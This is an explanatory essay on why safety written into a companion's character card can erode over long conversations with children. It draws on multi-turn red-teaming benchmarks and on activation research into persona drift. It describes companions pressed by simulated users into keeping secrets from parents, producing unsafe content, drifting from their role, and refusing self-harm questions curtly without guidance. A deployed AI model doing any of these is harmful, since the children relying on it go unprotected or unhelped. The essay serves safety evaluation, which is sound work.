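# Why persona-level safety in child-facing AI companions fails under pressure

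## What a child-facing AI companion is and what persona-level safety means

An AI companion is a chatbot, app character or toy built for ongoing, friend-like conversation. Users return to the same character, which greets them by name, brings up things they said before and answers as a friend, pet or storybook hero might. Adults use companions for friendship, role-play and romance. Children use some of the same apps, such as Character.AI, where users write and share their own characters, as well as newer talking toys.

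Talking toys are older than language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie chose its answers from more than 8,000 recorded lines, all written in advance (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, *If My Toy Could Talk*, 2026). Toys from newer makers such as Curio and Bondu run on large language models similar to those behind adult chatbots, so nobody has read their lines in advance. According to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), these toys inherit the models' known faults, including inappropriate content and unpredictable behaviour. The easiest way to steer such a toy is to describe a kind, careful character and tell the model to play it. The question here is whether that protects a child through a long conversation.

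### How many children use companions

Estimates of how many children use AI companions depend heavily on which products are counted. For *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 on behalf of eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They classed products marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance as companions, and those marketed for help with tasks as assistants. Of the children surveyed, 8% had ever used a companion (6% of those aged 10 to 12, 10% of teenagers) and 4% had used one in the past four weeks. By comparison, 78% had ever used an assistant such as ChatGPT.

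Torney (2025), of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gave a US Senate subcommittee a far larger figure in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, saying that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. His wider definition includes any general chatbot that someone uses for emotional support, which probably explains much of the difference.

The narrow figure is better for companion products, but it understates how many children have companion-like conversations. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covers 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, reports that 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI. Companion use is also higher among some children who may be more at risk. Of the Australian children with a diagnosed mental health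 condition, 17% had tried a companion. Only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it.

These are self-reports, and the Australian children came from an online panel, not a random sample. Neither survey covers children under nine, an obvious market for talking toys. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, the companion most Australian children had tried, moved to shut out under-18s in October 2025. According to the online safety organisation Internet Matters, under-18 accounts can now watch videos and scenes but cannot chat, and users who want to talk to a character must pass an age check that starts with a selfie. Toys, smaller apps and general assistants are still available to children.

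### How a companion produces a reply

A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. This pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document, gentle or vicious. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that habitually answers questions, stays polite and refuses harmful requests. Both stages change the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. What a child types to an ordinary companion does not change these weights.

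Everything else reaches the model as text. Before the conversation, the operator, the company that runs the companion, supplies standing instructions called the system prompt, which the user usually cannot see. The part that gives the companion its name, personality and relationship to the user is the character card. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companion models behave under pressure, used cards with three fields: a name, a description of who the character is to the user, and a personality that covers temperament and manner of speaking.

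Stored memories come next. Hwb's *Character.AI*, the Welsh government's guide for families, explains that characters on the platform retain information from recent chats and that users can choose facts for them to retain always. The conversation so far comes last. Each turn in it is one user message with the model's reply. The context is all the text the model receives before it replies. Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of a Character.AI post on prompt design, lists the contents of the company's prompts, including the character, the type of chat, facts about the user, pinned memories and the entire conversation history.

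The model produces a reply from this text, then starts from scratch for the next one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full history with every request. The developer can also write earlier replies that Claude never produced, and the model receives only the text.

The idea that a model "rereads" the conversation needs two qualifications. Anthropic now offers a trial feature that stores a conversation on its servers for a few minutes, so the developer doesn't have to resend it. Models also save and reuse intermediate results for earlier tokens, as Red Hat explains, so they don't have to recompute everything. But the output still depends on the earlier conversation because, in the standard design, the network compares each new token with every token before it, including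 the child's jokes and the operator's rules.

One small working example is Xiao and colleagues' research system, ToyTalk, which let 76 children aged seven to nine design AI versions of their own toys. Each child answered questions about the toy's job, personality and rules, and the software wrote the answers into the system prompt. For every message, the software combined those answers with classroom instructions, recent chat and any relevant passages from uploaded documents, then sent everything to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small general model from Meta.

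Many products add one more layer, a guard model, which is a separate model that checks messages or replies and can block them.

### Three places where safety can sit

Write a reply $r$ as a draw from the distribution

$$p_\theta(r \mid s, m, h)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt with its card, $m$ for stored memories and $h$ for the conversation up to the child's latest message. During a chat $\theta$ stays fixed, and so, in most products, does $s$. The history $h$ grows with every turn, and $m$ changes from one day to the next.

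Model-level safety consists of habits trained into the weights $\theta$. A safe behaviour is model-level if it persists when the card is replaced with a blank one.

System-level safety consists of checks outside the formula, such as guard models, age gates, time limits and alerts to parents. For example, Character.AI's version for under-18s has "additional and more conservative classifiers", according to the company's community guidelines as ConductAtlas reproduces them. Classifiers are programs that label text so that the company can filter it.

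Persona-level safety is safe behaviour that depends on the model continuing to play a character described to it as safe. It enters through $s$ and works only while the model acts on $s$. The behaviour disappears if the card is deleted, or if the card remains but the rest of the context outweighs it.

The second kind of loss matters more in practice. A product that puts the card into every request, as ToyTalk does, never loses the safety instructions, but they can have less influence relative to the rest of the context. Torney told the senators that in long chats safety instructions get "pushed out of the model's working memory". That can happen when an operator carelessly trims an overlong context.

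Several levels can contribute to the same behaviour. A companion that declines to describe a sexual act probably does so because of its post-training, its card and its guard model together. A companion that refuses to keep a child's secret from her parents is likely to do so only because of its card, since general models serve mostly adults, and keeping an adult's confidence is usually the right thing to do. Operators can expect the least help from general post-training with rules that are specific to children.

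### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a toymaker adds a character card to a general model and does nothing else. The toymaker's contribution to safety is entirely persona-level, but the toy also keeps the habits that the model's developer trained into it. In ToyTalk, 41 of 71 toy designs included a rule about civility, such as no bad words or no bullying, and 27 included a rule against hurting people. Such rules can overlap with the developer's training, since a post-trained model mostly avoids insults anyway. To find out whether a toy stays polite because of its card or its training, one would have to run the same model without the card.

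A general chatbot that has been told the user is nine is harder to classify. Any habit of speaking differently to children comes from training, which makes it model-level, but a line of text in the context triggers it. This is not strictly persona-level safety, because no card describes a character for the chatbot to play, but it has the same weakness, since it lasts only as long as that line influences the chatbot's replies. Evidence about cards is therefore relevant to it, with some caution. If the operator instead uses the age to switch on a stricter filter, the protection is clearly system-level.

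The third case is a model that a company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on conversations suitable for children. Its safe behaviour remains when any card is removed, so it is model-level. But training can also instil a character. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of adults who use role-play companions, distinguishes personas written into a prompt from personas built by post-training. According to the study, trained personas stay closer to their roles but require too much data and computation to be practical where users create characters quickly. This partly explains why cards are so common. A model may move away even from a trained character during a conversation, which is known as persona drift.

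### A fox for nine-year-olds

Bracken, an invented example, is a talking fox in an app for nine-year-olds. The company uses a general model and has written a card that describes Bracken as a young fox who lives in a wood, is the child's good friend, and is playful, gentle and slightly cheeky. The card's two rules are that Bracken never keeps a secret from a child's parents or asks the child to keep one, and that Bracken suggests telling a grown-up when a child is worried. The app stores a short summary of each day's chat. A guard model blocks sexual and violent text.

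Maya, who is nine, opens the app after school and asks Bracken, the fox, what it has been doing. Bracken says it has been chasing leaves. In her second message, Maya invents a den behind a waterfall that only the two of them know about, and Bracken gives it a mossy floor. In her third, she makes a rule that whatever foxes say in the den stays in the den, and Bracken agrees and thinks up a password. Then nosy badgers turn up, and Bracken helps her send them the wrong way. In her fifth message, Maya mentions that she broke her mother's blue bowl and hid the pieces under her bed, and Bracken asks whether she cut herself. In her sixth, she asks Bracken to keep the bowl a den secret and not tell Mum.

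According to the card, Bracken should refuse warmly and encourage Maya to tell her mother. If Maya had asked for this in her first message, the model would have had only the card and a plain request covered by one of its rules. By the sixth turn, it also has five turns in which Bracken has loyally kept den secrets. A reply in which the fox whispers the password and promises would break that one rule but fit the conversation and the rest of the card. A good model may well still refuse, but how often models do so needs to be measured.

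If Bracken promises, the day's summary might record that Bracken and Maya keep den secrets, and that line would then appear alongside the card in tomorrow's context. The guard model would detect no sex or violence. Maya has not attacked the system, and a broken bowl is a small matter, but the company wrote the rule with more serious secrets in mind.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on the card runs as follows.

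1. The companion's safety rests on the character it plays.
2. The model works that character out afresh from the context at each reply.
3. Ordinary use by children supplies context that shifts it.
4. Nothing outside the character reliably catches the result.

If all four hold, a well-written card cannot by itself keep a companion safe through a long conversation with a child. The argument does not apply to a product for which any of the four fails. *What children's design codes require* and *What the companion chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 require* cover operators' legal obligations, and *What a meaningful assurance standard would require* covers how an operator could prove a product safe.

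The first premise is too strong as a general claim. Liao and colleagues ran ten models through the same 1,300 settings, with simulated users who pressed for harmful behaviour. Each model received only the card, the dialogue so far and a fixed prompt to respond. Averaged over conversations of one to seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 3.8% of them and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. The cards were the same, so the difference lies mainly in the models. A companion built on GPT-5.6 Luna therefore gets a good deal of safety from the model itself. The premise is most plausible for child-specific rules, like Bracken's rule about secrets, which general training is least likely to cover. *Safeguards outside the character* discusses how much the other layers contribute to safety.

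The second premise may only describe how the model works. If it also means that nothing keeps the character steady from one reply to the next, it is open to doubt, because post-training gives a model settled habits. ToyTalk provides weak evidence on both sides. One child set up a toy as a fisherman, but the toy said it wasn't one when asked, and it still got this wrong after the child rewrote its purpose. Other toys kept the same name after a day's break. These toys ran on a very small model, so their lapses are little guide to how larger ones behave. *Persona drift inside the model* and *Many-shot jailbreaks and learning from the conversation* test this premise.

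Direct evidence shows that children supply the kind of context the third premise requires. In ToyTalk, 27 of 68 children gave their toys new traits simply by talking, and one told a toy who its sister was. Xiao and colleagues also found 58 episodes in which a toy did not behave as its child expected. In 12 of them, the toy had misunderstood, refused or ignored what the child wanted, and the child kept pressing every time. Only three of the 58 episodes led a child back to the settings page; in the rest, any repair happened in conversation. Real chats can also be long. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, collected Character.AI logs from users aged 13 to 21, and some took up to 40 minutes to read.

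None of this shows that a child's talk makes a companion unsafe. The traits that Xiao and colleagues describe were mostly harmless. The most common mismatch, in 36 of the 58 episodes, was a toy forgetting or contradicting something already established, which is a different failure from being drawn into the child's story. *Whether safety falls over a conversation or failures only add up* covers what happens as a conversation gets longer, *Gradual escalation by attackers and by ordinary children* covers how closely innocent talk resembles an attack, and *What tests with simulated children can show* covers how much can be concluded from the experiments.

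*Safeguards outside the character* covers the fourth premise. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents who were shown real companion chats tended to flag single events, such as one mention of suicide, while specialists in child development looked for patterns over time. A guard model that judges one message at a time is closer to the parents' approach and may miss those patterns. In Maya's chat with Bracken, it would flag nothing, because no single message would seem worth stopping.

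## Whether safety falls over a conversation or failures only add up

A child who talks to a companion for an hour is more likely to get an unsafe reply than a child who talks for a minute. One possible reason is accumulation, where every reply carries the same small risk and a longer chat contains more replies. The other is degradation, where replies become less safe as the chat goes on.

People often confuse falling safety with accumulating failures, but the two call for different remedies. If failures only accumulate, ten chats of seven turns are as risky as one chat of seventy, so splitting up a conversation achieves nothing and the operator has to make every reply safer. If safety falls during a conversation, ending the chat early or clearing the context would help. The distinction also matters for the case against relying on a character card. Failures would accumulate even if the character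 never changed, so a higher total in longer chats does not show that a child's messages change the character.

Let $h_t$ be the risk that the reply at turn $t$ is unsafe when all earlier replies were safe. The unsafe rate by turn $K$, meaning the share of conversations of $K$ turns with at least one unsafe reply, is then

$$U_K = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{K} (1 - h_t)$$

The risk at each turn, $h_t$, stays level if failures only add up and rises if safety degrades. In both cases, $U_K$, the chance of at least one unsafe reply by turn $K$, grows quickly. Even a constant risk of 1% per turn gives 7% by turn 7 and 63% by turn 100. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making models safe over several turns, states that this chance is never more than the sum of the chances at each turn, however the failures depend on one another.

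OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gives the example of a chatbot that points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI can observe long conversations that outsiders cannot, which makes its admission more credible. But it gave no failure rates, and a constant risk of failure in each reply could also produce a late failure after many safe ones.

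### Ten models under pressure for seven turns

CompanionEval is the largest source of data on companions and conversation length. Liao and colleagues ran ten models through the same 1,300 settings, with 100 simulated users for each of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, sexual misconduct, manipulation and control. GPT-4o wrote a matching character card and a two-sentence scenario for each user. The users range from school age to old age, so the test is not specifically about child safety.

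Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, played the user, with instructions to keep up the pressure whenever the companion deflected or tried to calm things down. The team generated new dialogues for every setting at each length of one, three, five and seven turns, making 52,000 attempted dialogues in total. Claude Sonnet 5 then gave each completed dialogue a single label. It labelled a dialogue unsafe if any reply showed the target harm, even if the companion recovered afterwards.

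Here are the unsafe rates, in percent, for four of the models and for the average of all ten. The last column shows what the rate would be by turn seven if every turn had carried the same risk as a one-turn dialogue, and is not from the study.

| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 7 turns at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 | 8.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 | 17.0 |
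| GPT-4o mini | 16.93 | 35.08 | 44.05 | 49.84 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 | 84.0 |
| Average of ten | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 | 51.4 |

The failure rate rose at every step for eight of the ten models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, it fell by about half a point or less between five and seven turns. A one-turn test would therefore have missed most of the failures, as Liao and colleagues conclude. They also write that safety risks increase as interactions become longer, which could mean either that models become less safe during a conversation or that more turns give them more chances to fail. The failure rate per conversation would rise in both cases. The same ambiguity affects *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that handle images as well as text and found more harmful responses in dialogues with more turns.

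### The risk at each turn

Liao and colleagues do not calculate the risk per turn, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the risk had stayed at its starting level of 9.8% per turn, about 51% of dialogues ($1 - 0.902^7$) would have gone wrong by turn seven. The observed figure was 28%, so the average risk per turn did not rise above its starting level, even with a user who kept pushing.

The timing of the failures gives a second estimate of the risk per turn. Among the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 16.42% first did so at turn 1, 43.56% after turn 3, and 15.92% at turn 6 or 7. By subtraction, 40.02% first failed at turn 2 or 3 and 27.64% at turn 4 or 5. Multiplying each share by 28.14%, the share of all dialogues that became unsafe, gives the fraction of all dialogues that first failed in those turns. Dividing that by the fraction still safe before those turns gives the risk.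 For turns 2 and 3 together, the risk is 11.3% divided by 95.4%, or 11.8%, which is about 6% per turn.

This is essentially the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use to study survival times. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to dialogues of up to ten turns and counts the first reply below a set safety score as the failure. The method could become standard for AI companions, since it needs only the turn at which each dialogue first failed.

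| Turns | Risk per turn, from the timing of first failures | Risk per turn, from comparing dialogues of different lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| 2–3 | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 4–5 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 6–7 | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The two columns give different risks for the first turn. They should match, because the printed instructions to the simulated user do not mention the length of the dialogue, so opening messages should be equally hard at every length. The difference may come from the judge, which had to quote at least one unsafe reply but not all of them. In a long dialogue, it may have quoted a blatant late failure and left out a milder early one. If so, the middle column understates the early risk and overstates the later risk. On either estimate, the risk was lower at the end than at the start.

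This fall in risk can come from averaging strong and weak models together, so it probably doesn't mean that companions get safer as a conversation goes on. With equal numbers of two companions, one that fails 30% of the time at every turn and one that fails 1% of the time, the average risk at turn 1 is 15.5%. By turn 7, most of the weak companion's dialogues have already gone wrong, so the dialogues still safe come largely from the strong one, and the average risk among them is about 4% even though neither companion has changed.

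Mixing models with different risks explains only part of the fall in CompanionEval. If each of the ten models had kept its own one-turn risk, the average failure rate by turn seven would have been about 44%, well above the actual 28%. Nine of the ten finished below their own constant-risk figure, and MiniMax-M3 finished slightly above. Differences between settings probably have a similar effect within each model. A model that is going to fail in a given setting often does so early, so the conversations that remain are mostly in settings it handles well.

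This sorting could also hide degradation, because the average risk might fall as the most fragile settings drop out, even while risk rises within every setting. CompanionEval therefore gives good evidence that failures add up. It shows no sign that replies get worse, but it cannot rule that out.

### When a judge scores every reply

Scoring every reply and continuing the dialogue after a bad one avoids this problem, because every dialogue stays in the data. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) does this with KIDBench, a test of how models answer children aged 7 to 11. KIDBench has 100 pairs of a scenario and a goal for the child, ten for each of ten topics, including self-harm, family trouble, online safety and one harmless topic for comparison. In each dialogue, a model playing the child asked five questions and the model under test answered them. Twelve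 models were tested, both with no mention of the child's age and with a system prompt that gave it as 7 to 11.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave each reply five scores from 1 to 5, for content safety, fit with the child's development, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. The quality of the reply at turn $t$ of dialogue $i$ is the mean of the five:

$$Q_{i,t} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{m=1}^{5} s_{i,t,m}$$

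The degradation slope comes from fitting a straight line through these scores,

$$Q_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + u_i + \epsilon_{i,t}, \qquad D_{\text{slope}} = -\beta_1$$

where $u_i$ lets each dialogue start at its own level and $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is the leftover variation. A slope of 0.2 means that quality falls by a fifth of a point per turn. The peak drop compares the first reply with the worst of the later ones:

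$$\text{peak drop} = Q_{i,1} - \min_{2 \le t \le 5} Q_{i,t}$$

The slope is more trustworthy than the peak drop. If a model's five scores varied randomly around one level, the first would be, on average, about one standard deviation above the lowest of the other four, so even a model that never degrades will normally show some peak drop.

The slopes for six of the twelve models, in points lost per turn, were as follows. A minus sign means that the replies improved.

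| Model | All scores, age not given | All scores, age given | Content safety, age not given | Emotional support, age not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.198 | 0.206 | 0.056 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.292 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.143 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 0.149 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −0.041 | 0.031 | −0.018 | −0.010 |

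Accumulation cannot explain this decline, because each score rates a single reply. The decline is large for some models. Llama-3.3-70B's score falls by 0.206 per turn, or about 0.8 points between the first reply and the fifth, on a scale that spans only four points. The scores of GPT-5-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, which are their makers' small models rather than their best, barely changed.

Stating the child's age in the system prompt is the closest thing in KIDBench to a character card, because it is a standing instruction that should make every reply more careful. It raised the quality of replies, but did not significantly change how fast quality declined over a conversation (p = 0.127) or the peak drop (p = 0.916).

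A p-value of 0.127 does not prove that the two rates are equal. Scores for ten of the twelve models declined slightly faster with the age than without it. This may be because a model that starts close to the maximum of 5 has more room to fall, not because the instruction did harm. The data show no tendency for the instruction to hold replies steady.

These slopes are also hard to read as degradation because the later questions were harder. In most scenarios the simulated child had a goal, such as asking innocently for more and more detail. On the harmless topic, with questions such as why the sky is blue, ten of the twelve models improved slightly over the five turns when they did not know the child's age, so five turns of talk evidently do not lower quality by themselves. Either the harder questions or the build-up of sensitive talk lowers the scores, and KIDBench cannot separate the two.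 A cleaner test would put the same question to the same model at turn 1 and again at turn 5.

Models that looked stable overall could still decline much faster on some topics. With the age given, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 0.039 points per turn across all topics, but 0.264 on questions about sex and bodily boundaries. Qwen-3.6-27B showed a similar gap. Each of these figures rests on ten dialogues, so they are rough, but they are a reason not to approve a companion for children based on its average slope.

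*TAF-MED* (2026) found the same mixture in another field. It tests medical advice in three-turn conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves, and a judge model labelled all 12,000 replies. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations. Every model was also unsafe more often at its second reply than at its first, which, again, accumulation cannot explain. The size of the risk depended on the follow-up question. When the first reply had been safe, the second was unsafe 79.9% of the time after a question that compared the user with other people, and 21.5% of the time after one about pharmacies or obtaining a drug. Some conversations also became safe again. Of the 2,521 that were unsafe at the second reply, 495 were safe at the third.

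### Beyond seven turns

Five or seven turns is a short chat for a child talking to a favourite character. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 days of contact, with up to seven turns a day and memories carried over between days. The simulated users were aged 3 to 29 and had high, moderate or low psychological vulnerability. Six models went through 432 of these month-long trials, and a judge model scored each day from 0 to 4.

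They conclude that short tests underestimate the risk and that an estimate becomes stable only after about 140 turns. The main evidence is a curve of the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day 1:

$$\text{share on day } t = \frac{\text{number of trials with } \bar{s}_{i,t} \ge s_{i,1}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials, $s_{i,1}$ is the score of trial $i$ on day 1, and $\bar{s}_{i,t}$ is its average score over the first $t$ days. By day 30 the share was between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model.

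Chance could produce most of this apparent steep decline. On day 1 every trial meets the condition by definition. If a companion's daily scores then varied at random around a fixed level, the running average would settle near that level. Roughly half of the trials would have started above it by luck, so the share meeting the condition would fall from 100% towards 50% and level off, even if the companion's safety never changed. The effect is stronger for trials that start at the maximum score of 4, because they can never meet the condition again after one lower score. This may be why GPT-5, the safest model overall, had the second-lowest share at day 30, at 43.1%. Comparing average scores on day 1 and day 30 would have been more informative.

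In the study's scenario about intimacy with adolescents, all six models scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards, while gradual testing of secrecy or exclusivity does not.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in its tests on suicide and self-harm and by 16% in its tests on harm to others. It does not give the rates before or after, so the remaining risk could be large or small. Still, the gains suggest that behaviour in long conversations responds to training.

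OpenAI also explains that a late reply can be harder to get right because an ordinary request may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. Suppose Maya, the nine-year-old in the den with Bracken the fox, had mentioned at turn 3 that an older boy frightens her. A promise of secrecy at turn 6 would then be far more dangerous than the same promise at turn 1. A companion that behaved identically at every turn would fail more often as the conversation went on, because what counts as a safe reply would change.

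### What counts as a failure

The two main tests define a bad reply differently. CompanionEval's judge was told to count refusing, redirecting and setting limits as safe, along with generic or awkward replies made in good faith. KIDBench's rubric requires more than refusal. If a child says that her parents keep shouting at each other and the companion replies flatly that it cannot discuss this, CompanionEval would probably pass the reply, while KIDBench would mark it down for its lack of emotional support and for failing to guide her to a suitable adult.

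Arif and colleagues attribute KIDBench's decline mainly to more generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, especially in the Llama models, and not to a general increase in harmful content. The Llama results fit that account, since emotional support scores fell several times faster than content safety scores. The results for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B fit it less well. Without information about the child's age, both models' content safety scores fell faster than any of their other four scores. Some small models therefore did produce less safe content, although the most common change was that warm replies became curt.

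Unhelpful refusals are common even in single replies. Arif and colleagues also put 500 one-off questions to 13 models without any sign that a child was asking, and 83.8% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Without such a sign, models can't be expected to respond as they would to a child, but an adult asking about self-harm also needs more than a refusal.

A companion can also do harm while following its instructions. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be hurting the child, 24.6% recommended going to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation. Bracken's card includes a rule never to keep a secret from a child's parents. That rule is good when the secret is a broken bowl, but if a child's father hits her, the fox could stay perfectly in character and send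 her back to him.

Relational harm, which works through the simulated relationship itself, is harder to count. Among the five safest models in CompanionEval, the average unsafe rate was 9.54% for the four relational categories (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) and 6.37% for the other nine. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that general safety does not carry over to relationships. The gap matters less for children, because nearly all of it comes from infidelity, and a friend-character for a nine-year-old should not have a romantic relationship with the child. The infidelity category covers behaviour that a user could experience as cheating, such as a companion's romantic interest in someone else, and GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 27% of those dialogues. The other three relational categories average about 6.5%, almost the same as the nine non-relational ones.

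The slower relational harms may matter more, and they can occur without any single reply that a judge would call unsafe. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, the weakest areas were users' trust in the companion as an authority, at 2.64 out of 4, and emotional dependence, at 2.78. For simulated children aged 3 to 6, the lowest scores were for treating the companion as an authority and believing it was alive. Siding with parents was among the stronger areas, which is mildly reassuring about rules like Bracken's.

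Persona-level safety can therefore "fail" in a long conversation in three ways: the companion produces forbidden content, stops being kind, or stays kind in a way that does a child no good. The evidence for a decline from reply to reply is strongest for loss of kindness, and it comes mostly from weaker models. The type of failure matters to an operator choosing a fix, because making Bracken refuse more readily would probably improve its results on CompanionEval but could easily make them worse on KIDBench.

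## Persona drift inside the model

Scoring a companion's replies can show that they are getting worse, but not whether the model's persona has changed. A curt answer may come from a model that has left its role or from one that is playing it badly. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for the change directly in the numbers the model computes as it writes.

### Activations and the Assistant Axis

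A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text the model is processing. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as flattery.

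Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates a model's default character, the helpful assistant that post-training produces, from the other characters it can play. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles that ran from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts for each role, which made 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed the replies that were not in character. Averaging the activations over the remaining replies gave a point for each role, and the same questions without a role gave a point for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

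$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default assistant, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles the model played fully. To place a new reply on the axis, one multiplies its average activation by $v$, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more the reply resembles the default assistant rather than role-play.

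Any two averages differ in some direction, so the subtraction alone proves little. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, gives better evidence. When it was applied to the roles alone, the leading direction was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models, with evaluators and analysts at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this direction but nearer the middle of the next nine.

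The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues added a multiple of $v$ to the activations, a technique called steering, the models became harder to talk into harmful roles. Steering the other way made them more likely to adopt a role completely, with an invented name and life story.

Still, the axis captures only part of a character. All the differences between roles together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the assistant's one true location. Results for a single direction also may not carry over to another model. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing one direction made Qwen-7B give in to users' pressure about a quarter less often, but the same procedure had no effect in a different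 model family.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. To make sure the results did not depend on one simulated user, they repeated the runs with three models in that role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

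The models stayed near their default persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This drift occurred in all three models and with all three simulated users, although nobody was trying to break them.

The team also sorted users' messages by how far the model's next reply was from its default persona. Replies close to the default tended to follow requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice. Replies far from it tended to follow emotional disclosure, requests to write in a particular voice, and pressure on the model to describe its own inner life. The disclosures could be about ordinary events, such as a user's hands shaking badly in a pottery class.

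Close equivalents of the three kinds of message that made the models drift are common in children's conversations with companions. A child tells a talking fox that nobody sat with her at lunch, asks it to talk like a pirate, or asks whether it gets lonely when she switches it off. Messages of the kind that steadied the models, such as requests for a checklist, are rare.

A move away from the default is not always a fault, however. The axis measures resemblance to a general assistant, and a lonely child may well need a different manner. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, found that giving a model the persona of a friend or a therapist made it soothe the user more. The two personas had opposite effects on how much the model reframed the problem and how much it endorsed what the user said. Lay evaluators particularly struggled to spot endorsement.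 A parent reading the chat might therefore notice a companion's warmth but miss that it agrees with everything the child says.

### Whether drift builds up by itself

One of Lu and colleagues' results casts doubt on the idea that each emotional message pushes the model a little further into drift. Lambert (2026) describes drift this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writing that it "accumulates turn by turn".

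Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and tested how well each message predicted the position of the reply that followed. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message and much less on its previous position.

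A model that simply responds to the latest message should produce a low figure for the change. Suppose its position depends only on that message and chance, and successive messages are unrelated. The change is the difference between two positions, and the latest message affects only one of them, so it would explain half as much of the change as of the position, or 0.27 to 0.39. Successive messages in a real conversation resemble each other, which lowers the figure further because a sad message after another sad message leaves little change to predict. If each message instead pushed the model from its existing position, the messages should have predicted the change much better, unless random variation hid the effect.

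The good fit for position, 53% to 77%, may partly reflect the kind of conversation rather than the latest message in particular. The analysis pooled all four domains, and a message about a bug also indicates that the whole conversation is about code.

A case study supports the conclusion more directly. The first message to Qwen 3 32B cast it as a broker of illegal information, and its position moved far from the default. Later the user asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and the position returned to the normal range. The model had answered the earlier harmful requests in every repeated run, but it refused the next one in half of them, even though the first message was still in its context.

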